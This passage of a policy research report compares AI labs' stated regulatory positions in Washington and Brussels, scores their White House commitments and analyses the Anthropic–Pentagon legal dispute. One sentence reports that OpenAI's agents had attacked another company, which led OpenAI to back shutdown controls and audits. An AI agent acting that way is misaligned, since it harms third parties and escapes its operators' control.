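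*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, provides the most thorough evidence on the 2023 White House commitments. It scores all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, on 30 indicators that each use wording from the commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. Wang and her co-authors excluded leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

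The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The table shows the results for the five frontier labs that signed, which do not include xAI.

| Pledge | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | All 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
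| Model security | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| Outside reporting | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Provenance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| **Overall** | **83%** | **80%** | **77%** | **73%** | **67%** | **53%** |

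The provenance scores are high partly because companies that made no audio or visual models passed automatically. Anthropic, whose Claude models produced only text, scored 100 percent. The study also gives two averages for model security, 17 and 23 percent, only because Palantir, a data analytics company, has full marks in the tables but zero in the text.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only the public reporting pledge committed companies to publish anything, and a lab has good reason not to describe how it protects its models from thieves. Meta's zero for model security therefore shows only that the researchers found no public evidence that it protected its models.

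Small gaps between companies, such as OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic, also mean little. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 76 percent. If about 53 percent of their first scores were passes, as in the final results, Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.51, well below the 0.67 minimum. The team discussed every disagreement, so the final scores are probably more reliable than the first ones.

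Wang and her co-authors praised Anthropic's commitments page as a good way to report progress, although the Midas Project had found a few months earlier that the White House pledges were missing from it. The deletion is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic scored zero on helping with society's greatest challenges while the pledges were still on the page. It also continued to let the government test its models after the deletion, a practice that had earned it a point for sharing information with government.

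Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through their 2024 agreements with the AI Safety Institute. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft would have earned it in May 2026, raising their overall scores to 80 and 77 percent if nothing else had changed. By then the Trump administration had dropped "safety" from the institute's name, yet the two companies were doing more of what they had promised the Biden White House.

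All 16 companies also received a point for belonging to the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organizations that advised on measurement. But NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a company shared anything useful.

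The evidence stops in December 2024, so the scores can't show whether the labs' conduct changed along with their requests in 2025. Repeating the study now would be harder. Some transparency practices that Anthropic had followed voluntarily became compulsory in California in January 2026, so a lab that publishes the same information today may only be obeying the law. Other evidence may never become public. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House was drafting a voluntary framework for vetting models before release and planned to show the details only to selected companies.

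### When a reframing counts as a shift

The decision test ignores a company's reasons when the five fields match. Paulo Carvão, a co-author of the Harvard study of the RFI comments, has made an argument that could be used against this rule. In an article about the institute's first renaming, Carvão (2025) argued that "language is never neutral" because how people describe an institution reflects how they understand its purpose. He saw the new name as part of a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation and speed.

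Framing can affect which agency handles a problem, which risks the agency studies and which remedies look suitable. Officials who think of AI as a consumer safety problem may turn to product tests and lawsuits, while those who think of it as a national security problem are more likely to consider classified evaluations and export controls, and less likely to ask whether a hiring system discriminates.

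The center's work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, gives some support to this view. The two announced a research partnership in February 2025, before the center was first renamed. In October 2026, after the second renaming, Scale published a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers people could use for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Safety research had continued under two new names, but the government chose the subject after Scale asked which national security area to start with.

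MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, played down the first renaming, saying the center's core mission was the same. That was a reasonable description of the testing agreements, but not of the center's mandate, which had narrowed.

A better reply to Carvão is that the coding test already captures much of what worries him. When a new frame changes which risks model testing covers or which agency runs it, the coder will record that change in the instrument or enforcer field. Coding it as a change of framing too would count it twice. If no field has changed, any effect of the new frame is still a prediction.

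The prediction is still worth recording, because a company's reasons for a request suggest when it might drop it. A lab that wants compulsory tests because AI could help terrorists has the same reason to want them whatever China does. A lab that wants them because it thinks they will help keep America ahead of China may abandon them once they seem to slow American companies down.

A reframing should count as a shift if the new reason excludes something the old request covered, or if the company also uses the new reason to argue for weaker rules elsewhere. If a lab cited competition with China first to support strict domestic standards, as Amodei did, and later to support relief from state laws, as OpenAI did, its position would have shifted, even if it repeated its request for testing word for word. Meta's defense of open models is only a reframing, because Meta wanted the government to leave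 them unrestricted in both 2024 and 2025.

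## Whether the labs said the same in Brussels and Washington

Comparing what a lab told Brussels and Washington in the same year helps check how much the White House's question shaped its answers, because the company and its models are the same and only the audience and the law differ.

In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was preparing to simplify its digital laws. That autumn it invited companies to suggest changes, which encouraged them to ask for lighter rules, much as the RFI had. The labs' statements from July 2025, when they were deciding whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, are therefore better evidence than their October submissions.

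### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk. Separate rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

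The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and a company that doesn't sign it still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

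### Who signed, and with what reservations

OpenAI announced on 11 July that it would sign the EU code of practice, becoming the second company to do so, after France's Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said it would sign only if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the current text. It also complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses.

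Meta refused a week later. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Anthropic made its announcement on 21 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Its statement was the most supportive of the labs' statements. Anthropic welcomed the Code's "mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks" as a baseline for holding companies accountable, but said the rules should stay flexible because methods for assessing risks were still developing.

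In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe. It cited departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates Google's announcement to 30 July and xAI's to the next day. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

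Microsoft said the least. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that it was "likely we will sign" but that the company still had to read the documents, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Microsoft was on the first list of signatories on 1 August.

That list had 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission's page named 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Companies may have merged, closed or withdrawn. Because the list changes, researchers should save a dated copy, as they would for a lab's own web pages.

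### OpenAI's lobbying in 2022 and 2023

The clearest documentary evidence that a lab's public and private requests differed comes from Brussels. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. It was published on 20 June 2023, five weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper that September.

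In the white paper, OpenAI proposed changes to the wording of drafts then under discussion:

- **Misuse:** One draft exempted a provider from the high-risk rules if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless it had reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would encourage companies not to look for misuse. It wanted the exemption to depend on whether the provider ruled out those uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took "reasonable" measures against it.
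- **Realistic content:** Another draft would have classed a system as high-risk if its text could pass for a person's. OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on the Act's labelling duties.
- **Updates:** The Act would have required a new conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the legal requirements, after any substantial change. OpenAI wanted an exception for changes that made a system safer. If such a change turned out to cause harm, the provider would have to undo it and have the system assessed before trying again.

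OpenAI's objection to the misuse clause was reasonable, because the draft penalized companies for knowing about problems. But under OpenAI's replacement wording, the provider would assess its own system with no outside check. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

The contrast with Altman's Senate testimony is less stark than TIME's headline suggests. The white paper came eight months before the testimony, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The paper was about systems such as GPT-3, whereas Altman wanted licensing for models well beyond those of 2023. One could consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and strict ones for a far more capable successor. The two positions conflict more clearly on who should check the systems, because Altman asked senators for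 independent audits.

In his testimony that May, Altman asked for a new regulator, which was then only an idea. Later that month, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act, a detailed law that would cover products OpenAI was already selling. He also said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a threat he soon withdrew.

Perrigo reports that the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment on realistic content. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for." Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to reduce the Act's burden on providers of general-purpose systems, so the outcome doesn't show that OpenAI's paper persuaded anyone.

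The first page of the released copy of the white paper has a Commission reference number dated 11 May 2023, five days before Altman testified. That is not when the paper was written, and a researcher who assumed it was would find a much sharper contradiction than the real one.

### What European records add

American lobbying reports could not have revealed the white paper's contents. The EU keeps different records, and the most useful ones become public only when someone requests them.

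| What a researcher wants to know | In Brussels | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| How much a company spent | A yearly estimate, given as a range, in the EU Transparency Register | A quarterly figure to the nearest $10,000 in the LD-2 |
| Whom it met | Published logs of meetings with commissioners and senior officials, with dates and subjects | The chambers and agencies it contacted, without dates or officials' names |
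| What it asked for | Minutes and lobbyists' papers, if someone requests them | Public comments and letters; agency records on request, but not those of Congress |

Like the LD-2, the Transparency Register shows which laws a company tracks but not what it wants changed. The meeting logs are more precise about timing but describe the subject in only a few words. Document requests can supply the missing detail, but the American Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and not Congress, so a similar paper that OpenAI gave to a senator's staff could stay private indefinitely.

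Document requests are slow and give an incomplete picture. TIME published the white paper nine months after OpenAI sent it. Officials can release only what they wrote down or received. Companies that journalists investigate will also look more inconsistent than those they ignore.

Some national registers disclose more, and the German parliament's publishes position papers in full. These include two submissions to the Commission's consultation on simplifying digital law: Meta (2025), dated 14 October, and *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025). The second paper's attention to Google Search and web browsers suggests that Google submitted it, but this is not enough evidence to code it as Google's position.

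### Position by position

In the table, a pair is consistent if the company stated a preference in both Brussels and Washington and the two preferences point the same way. It is inconsistent if the company supported a binding duty in one place but opposed or qualified it in the other. All other pairs are not comparable. Signing the Code counts as accepting its contents, not as stating a preference for them. Washington had no AI Act deadlines to postpone, so the closest American equivalent to a delay is the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. For Meta and Microsoft, the evidence on the RFI comes from press accounts.

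| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Not comparable: pointed to its published safety reports in Brussels, but asked Washington to protect information it shared | Consistent: wanted companies to disclose how they manage risks | Consistent: opposed exposing trade secrets | Not comparable: objected in Brussels, but had no main US ask | Not comparable: signature only |
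| Incident reporting | Not comparable: accepted it by signing, but had no main US ask in 2025 | Not comparable: accepted it by signing, and backed it in California | Not comparable: accepted it by signing, but had no main US ask | Not comparable: wanted clearer definitions in Brussels, but had no main US ask | Not comparable: signature only |
| Testing and outside evaluation | Not comparable: accepted compulsory EU evaluation by signing, but proposed voluntary US tests | Inconsistent: welcomed compulsory risk assessment in Brussels, but made compulsory tests conditional in Washington | Not comparable: wanted other governments to accept US test results, but didn't raise this when signing | Consistent: argued that agreed standards don't exist, though its US statement dates from 2024 | Not comparable: signature only |
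| Copyright | Consistent: wanted access to training data, but pressed much harder in Washington | Not comparable: silent in both | Consistent: resisted new limits on training | Consistent: wanted US law to permit training and EU law not to cover training elsewhere | Not comparable: wanted public data in Washington, but only signed in Brussels |
| Delay | Not comparable: backed the moratorium, but asked Brussels only for simpler rules | Not comparable: opposed the moratorium, but stated no view on an EU delay | Not comparable: backed the moratorium, but only a trade group spoke for it in Brussels | Not comparable: wanted to pause the AI Act, but its view of the moratorium is unclear | Not comparable: no stated view in either |

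Six pairs are consistent, one is inconsistent and 18 are not comparable. Most of the evidence needed to detect inconsistencies is missing, so reporting that the labs were consistent in six cases out of seven would be misleading.

Timing may partly explain Anthropic's inconsistency. It wrote its letter to the White House in March and issued its statement on the Code in July, when it also told the White House that transparency standards were a crucial next step. In Europe, Anthropic was welcoming a duty to assess risks that was already law, whereas in Washington it had to propose from scratch what Congress or an agency should do.

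Google's two statements on copyright look different because EU and US law differ. EU law already has an exception for text and data mining, from which copyright owners can opt out. American developers rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. Google could therefore seek much the same freedom to train models in both places by asking Washington to protect exceptions and asking Brussels not to depart from existing law.

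Meta's requests were also consistent with each other. If the US government declared training to be fair use and EU copyright law did not apply to training done abroad, Meta could train a model in the United States under the American rule and sell it in Europe. OpenAI was far more restrained in Brussels, where it suggested only that the EU consider how its rules affect the supply of training data. It had told the White House that the race for AI would be over without fair use.

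### One law for 27 countries

OpenAI and Google both told American officials that a patchwork of state laws was a burden. The AI Act also tests that complaint, because it is mostly a single set of rules for 27 countries. A company that objected only to the patchwork should have been fairly content with it.

Google also worried about the content of the Act and the Code. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* had called for European AI rules to be reviewed and simplified, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, before the labs had to decide about the Code. So neither company needed encouragement from the White House to ask for lighter regulation in 2025, though OpenAI's requests in Brussels were milder and mainly on behalf of smaller firms.

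Meta went furthest, asking the Commission in its October submission to pause the whole Act and delete the chapter on general-purpose models. It called the chapter "safety theater" and argued that the 10²⁵ threshold measures computing power rather than danger. For example, a huge translation model might be harmless, while a small model trained for influence operations could be dangerous. Meta also complained that the Act relies on testing standards that do not exist, an objection it had made to SB 1047 in 2024. Its opposition predates the October consultation, since Kaplan had refused the Code in July, but the consultation may have led Meta to ask for more.

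Other critics of computing thresholds reached different conclusions. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for covering more of them. *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* proposes raising the threshold to 10²⁶, the general figure in Biden's revoked order, and seeking a way to cover efficient models with similar capabilities. A coder who recorded only "objects to compute threshold" would treat these three positions as one.

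Meta also took conflicting positions within its submission. It argued that the chapter on general-purpose models was unnecessary because existing EU laws, including data protection law, could deal with harms from AI, but it also asked the EU to loosen data protection law.

### Requests for delay

Like American labs, some large European companies wanted more time. In July 2025, nearly 50 of their chief executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission declined at that stage.

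In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules for many high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, welcomed the delay but wanted "bolder" changes, including a higher computing threshold. CCIA Europe (2026) still called for "realistic implementation deadlines" in a January position paper. The delay became law in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

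Google did not request a delay in its own statement on the Code, so this is evidence only of the trade group's position. The delay also mattered less to frontier labs than the headlines suggested, because it covered high-risk uses and left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

### How much a signature shows

All the labs had to comply with the AI Act from August 2025, but they could choose whether to prove compliance through the Code or in some other way. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that disliked the Act could therefore have good reason to sign. Under OpenAI's August 2025 proposal to Governor Newsom, signing would also have exempted the company from California's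 rules. On its help pages, OpenAI describes the training data summaries it now publishes as part of "our obligations" under the Act, which suggests compliance rather than enthusiasm.

Signing also had some downside. Bertuzzi reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Although the labs had echoed that government's language that spring, they did not simply follow its lead on the Code. This is modest evidence of independence, but it doesn't show that they supported the underlying duties.

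Refusing to sign is stronger evidence of a lab's position than signing, because Meta accepted the prospect of closer inspection and gave up the benefits of signing. xAI's decision is informative for the same reason. It signed one chapter and rejected two, which showed that its main objections were to the rules on transparency and copyright rather than those on catastrophic risk.

The Code resembles the voluntary partnership that OpenAI had proposed to the White House in March, except that binding law backs the Code. Signing it is not enough to show that OpenAI was inconsistent, because the law would have remained in force even if OpenAI had declined. To show inconsistency, a researcher would need a statement in which OpenAI said that the EU was right to make the duties compulsory.

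The labs clearly changed their framing. In March, OpenAI and Anthropic both invoked American dominance, but in July OpenAI wrote of AI "of Europe, by Europe, and for Europe", and Anthropic wrote of Europe "competing effectively on the global stage". These reasons are hard to reconcile even where the requests are compatible, so comparing the labs' stated motives would show more inconsistency than comparing their requests.

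### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking these rules. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over new models in August 2026 and will gain them in 2027 over models that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

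These powers make it riskier to sign the Code and then ignore it. They don't change what researchers can infer from the 2025 signatures, because the labs signed at least a year before they could be fined. The powers should produce better evidence in future. If a lab contests a request for documents or challenges a fine in court, it will have to state which duties it thinks go too far, and a researcher can compare that argument with what the lab says about similar American rules.

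Labs' conduct outside Europe may be even more revealing. In August 2026 Anthropic began adding machine-readable marks to Claude's text and images for users everywhere, after signing a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. EU law did not require it to mark output for Americans. Anthropic may support labelling as a general policy, or it may have found one worldwide system cheaper than identifying users in Europe.

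## Why positions changed and how the explanations can be tested

OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for lighter rules in Brussels as well as Washington, so the wording of the White House's question can't be the only reason the labs' requests changed. Several other explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true. We can still test them, because they differ on when a company should have changed its position, which companies should have changed most and which requests should have changed.

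### Seven explanations

One explanation is that the labs wanted the goodwill of an administration that could give them contracts, permits and export licences. R Street attributes part of the change by Altman and others to the new White House, including Vice President JD Vance's warning in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. The labs made their submissions a few weeks later. A company could have kept its earlier views and still seen that a request for a licensing agency would fail and might annoy officials whose help it needed.

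Commercial growth could have had the same effect under any president. Brakel thinks the companies have little choice, because they act in the interest of their shareholders. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion by early 2026. A rule that delayed a launch would therefore have cost both companies far more than in 2023.

Others attribute the change to competition with China. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and if a Chinese lab could build models nearly as good as American ones, rules that slowed American labs would look riskier. R Street found that the race with China had become Congress's dominant concern about AI. Brakel sees the China argument as a lobbying tactic that presents any government action as surrender.

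The labs may also have sincerely revised their views. Anthropic explains its own shift this way, arguing in 2024 that the science of AI safety was too young for prescriptive rules. Years of building and testing models probably taught the labs something about which rules would work.

Marcus doubts that Altman held any conviction in the first place. He describes Altman as "phenomenal at reading the room" and notes that Altman also told senators in 2023 that content creators should benefit from AI, although OpenAI later sought exemptions from copyright law. A more charitable explanation is that Altman meant what he said but had never worked out which licence he would accept, because no bill was imminent.

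Staff departures may also explain some of the changes. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024. If people like them had argued internally for strict rules, the company's policy requests might have softened after they left.

The seventh explanation is the solicitation effect: the government asked about accountability in 2023 and about unnecessary burdens in 2025.

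| Explanation | When positions should change | Who should change most | Which requests should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | After the November 2024 election | Labs that need most from the federal government | Those the White House dislikes |
| Growth and investors | Gradually, under any president | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those that delay launches or add liability |
| China | After January 2025 | All American labs | Limits on American developers |
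| Revised views | After new evidence, in any year | Labs with that evidence | The same ones in every venue, with reasons |
| Support never firm | When a detailed bill appears | Labs with vague requests | Those the bill would make real |
| Departures | In the months after people leave | OpenAI | Those the departed staff favored |
| Altered question | When the question changes | All labs about equally | Only those in the answers to it |

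### What the dates rule out

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 eleven weeks before the 2024 election and five months before DeepSeek released R1, so neither event can have started its resistance to binding state rules. It also seems unlikely that OpenAI was trying to win Trump's favor in advance, because the same letter praised Biden's executive order.

The timing of OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the theory that its support for regulation was never firm, because the bill was the first to contain much of what Altman had proposed. The timing also fits commercial growth as an explanation. OpenAI opposed the bill three months after Sutskever and Leike left, but it had lobbied for a lighter AI Act in 2022, while both were still there. The main alternative explanation is that OpenAI meant what it wrote and objected only to a state making the rules.

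By March 2025, however, OpenAI wanted federal testing to be voluntary as well. Most of its March proposals came from its *Economic Blueprint* of 13 January, published a week before R1 but two months after the election. Goodwill could therefore still explain this later step, while R1 seems more like a new argument for a position OpenAI had already reached.

Anthropic faced the same administration and still supported compulsory testing, though only if evidence showed critical risks. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium on state laws in June 2025. The next month the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the company announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government. A lab could evidently disagree with the White House about AI legislation in 2025 and still win federal business. The change of administration also cannot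 explain why Anthropic had weakened its requests by July 2024, when Biden was president.

OpenAI's call for mandatory federal rules in September 2026 is harder to explain with the goodwill theory. Trump was still president and preferred voluntary arrangements, but OpenAI's own agents had since attacked another company. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 20 October, OpenAI went further and supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SB 1047 would have required both a means of shutdown and outside audits.

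OpenAI's request for rules looks like a revision of views after new evidence. It could also be self-protection, since a company in trouble over safety has reason to look responsible. White House policy had also changed when an executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency. The request probably offended officials less than it would have in March 2025, but OpenAI was still asking for more than they wanted to give.

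The request to preempt state law may have a simpler explanation than any of the seven. R Street counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. OpenAI and Google faced much less state legislation in 2023, so they could have added this request without changing their views.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic faced consequences for disagreeing with the administration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest account of the facts.

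Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing law.

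On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both dangerous and essential.

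Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue, if the measures stayed fully in force. It made these forecasts as a litigant, and a preliminary injunction in March limited the damage. In April the federal appeals court in Washington described the harm as "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend a separate designation,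 according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

The department had used two laws, which led to two court cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and on a department memo that listed the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as a reason for distrust. She also noted that negotiations had continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, the official who had written that memo emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

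On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation". Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

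Part of the difference comes from the laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A permanent injunction now blocks the designation in the California case, but the one in the Washington case remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026).

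On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases.

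Anthropic still has some government work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models. But on 1 December, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams in the United States could now use Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, through Amazon's government cloud.

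### Why this doesn't show that other labs sold their positions

The dispute makes the goodwill explanation more believable, because it shows that the administration was willing to seriously harm a company that defied it. Amodei seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In a leaked internal memo, which the California court summarized, he wrote that the department disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. But he wrote the memo in the heat of the moment, hours after the break and as OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

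A threat made in 2026 can't have caused a change in 2025. Other labs might have foreseen that the administration would punish dissent, but in mid-2025 they could see it giving contracts to Anthropic, the lab that disagreed with it most openly.

The dispute was also about how the military could use Claude, not about AI legislation. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing the department, which is different from punishing it for supporting a bill. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, contested even that finding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". On this view, the government acted against Anthropic because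 of a contract term, not its opinions.

OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. In March, skeptics argued that the agreement's vague wording might still permit surveillance, as the AI Safety Newsletter noted. If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon can't have objected to the limits alone. If they are looser, OpenAI made a concession in a contract, but that wouldn't explain why it had dropped its support for licensing a year earlier. OpenAI also called for mandatory rules in September 2026, after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

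The dispute is likely to matter more for how labs behave from now on. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that the appeals court's decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. The America First Policy Institute cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI when it urged the court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Researchers should therefore be slower to treat a lab's silence about risk after March 2026 as evidence of its beliefs.

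### What six companies can show

Two courts had private emails, an internal memo and sworn declarations about the Anthropic dispute. They looked at much the same facts but reached different conclusions about why the government had acted. Researchers who want to know why OpenAI stopped calling for licensing have only its public statements, and statistics can't make up for the missing evidence.

An interrupted time series measures something repeatedly before and after an event, then tests whether it jumped or changed direction:

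yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the measure at time t, such as a score for how strongly a lab supports compulsory testing, and a is its starting level. The event happens at time T, and Dₜ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. b is the existing trend, c is the jump at the event, d is the change in trend, and eₜ is random variation.

To use this method on OpenAI, a researcher would want perhaps a dozen comparable statements from before the election and another dozen from after it, made at regular intervals. OpenAI made only a handful, in different settings. Its lobbying reports are regular, but they cover only five quarters before 2025 and measure spending instead of positions. Even with a perfect series, a researcher would have trouble separating the effect of Trump's return from that of DeepSeek's R1, which was released the day he took office.

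A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. Suppose a researcher scores requests for testing as 3 if compulsory, 2 if compulsory after a finding of risk, 1 if voluntary and 0 if absent. On this scale, OpenAI went from 3 in 2023 to 1 in March 2025, and Anthropic went from 3 in Amodei's testimony to 2. The estimate is (1 − 3) − (2 − 3), or −1. If the researcher instead uses Anthropic's more cautious comment of June 2023 as its baseline, Anthropic starts at 2 and the estimate doubles to −2.

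Neither number measures Trump's effect on OpenAI, because Anthropic faced the same change of government. The method needs a comparison group that the change did not affect, and whose positions would otherwise have moved in parallel with OpenAI's. No American frontier lab meets the first condition. Checking the second would require several measurements from before the election.

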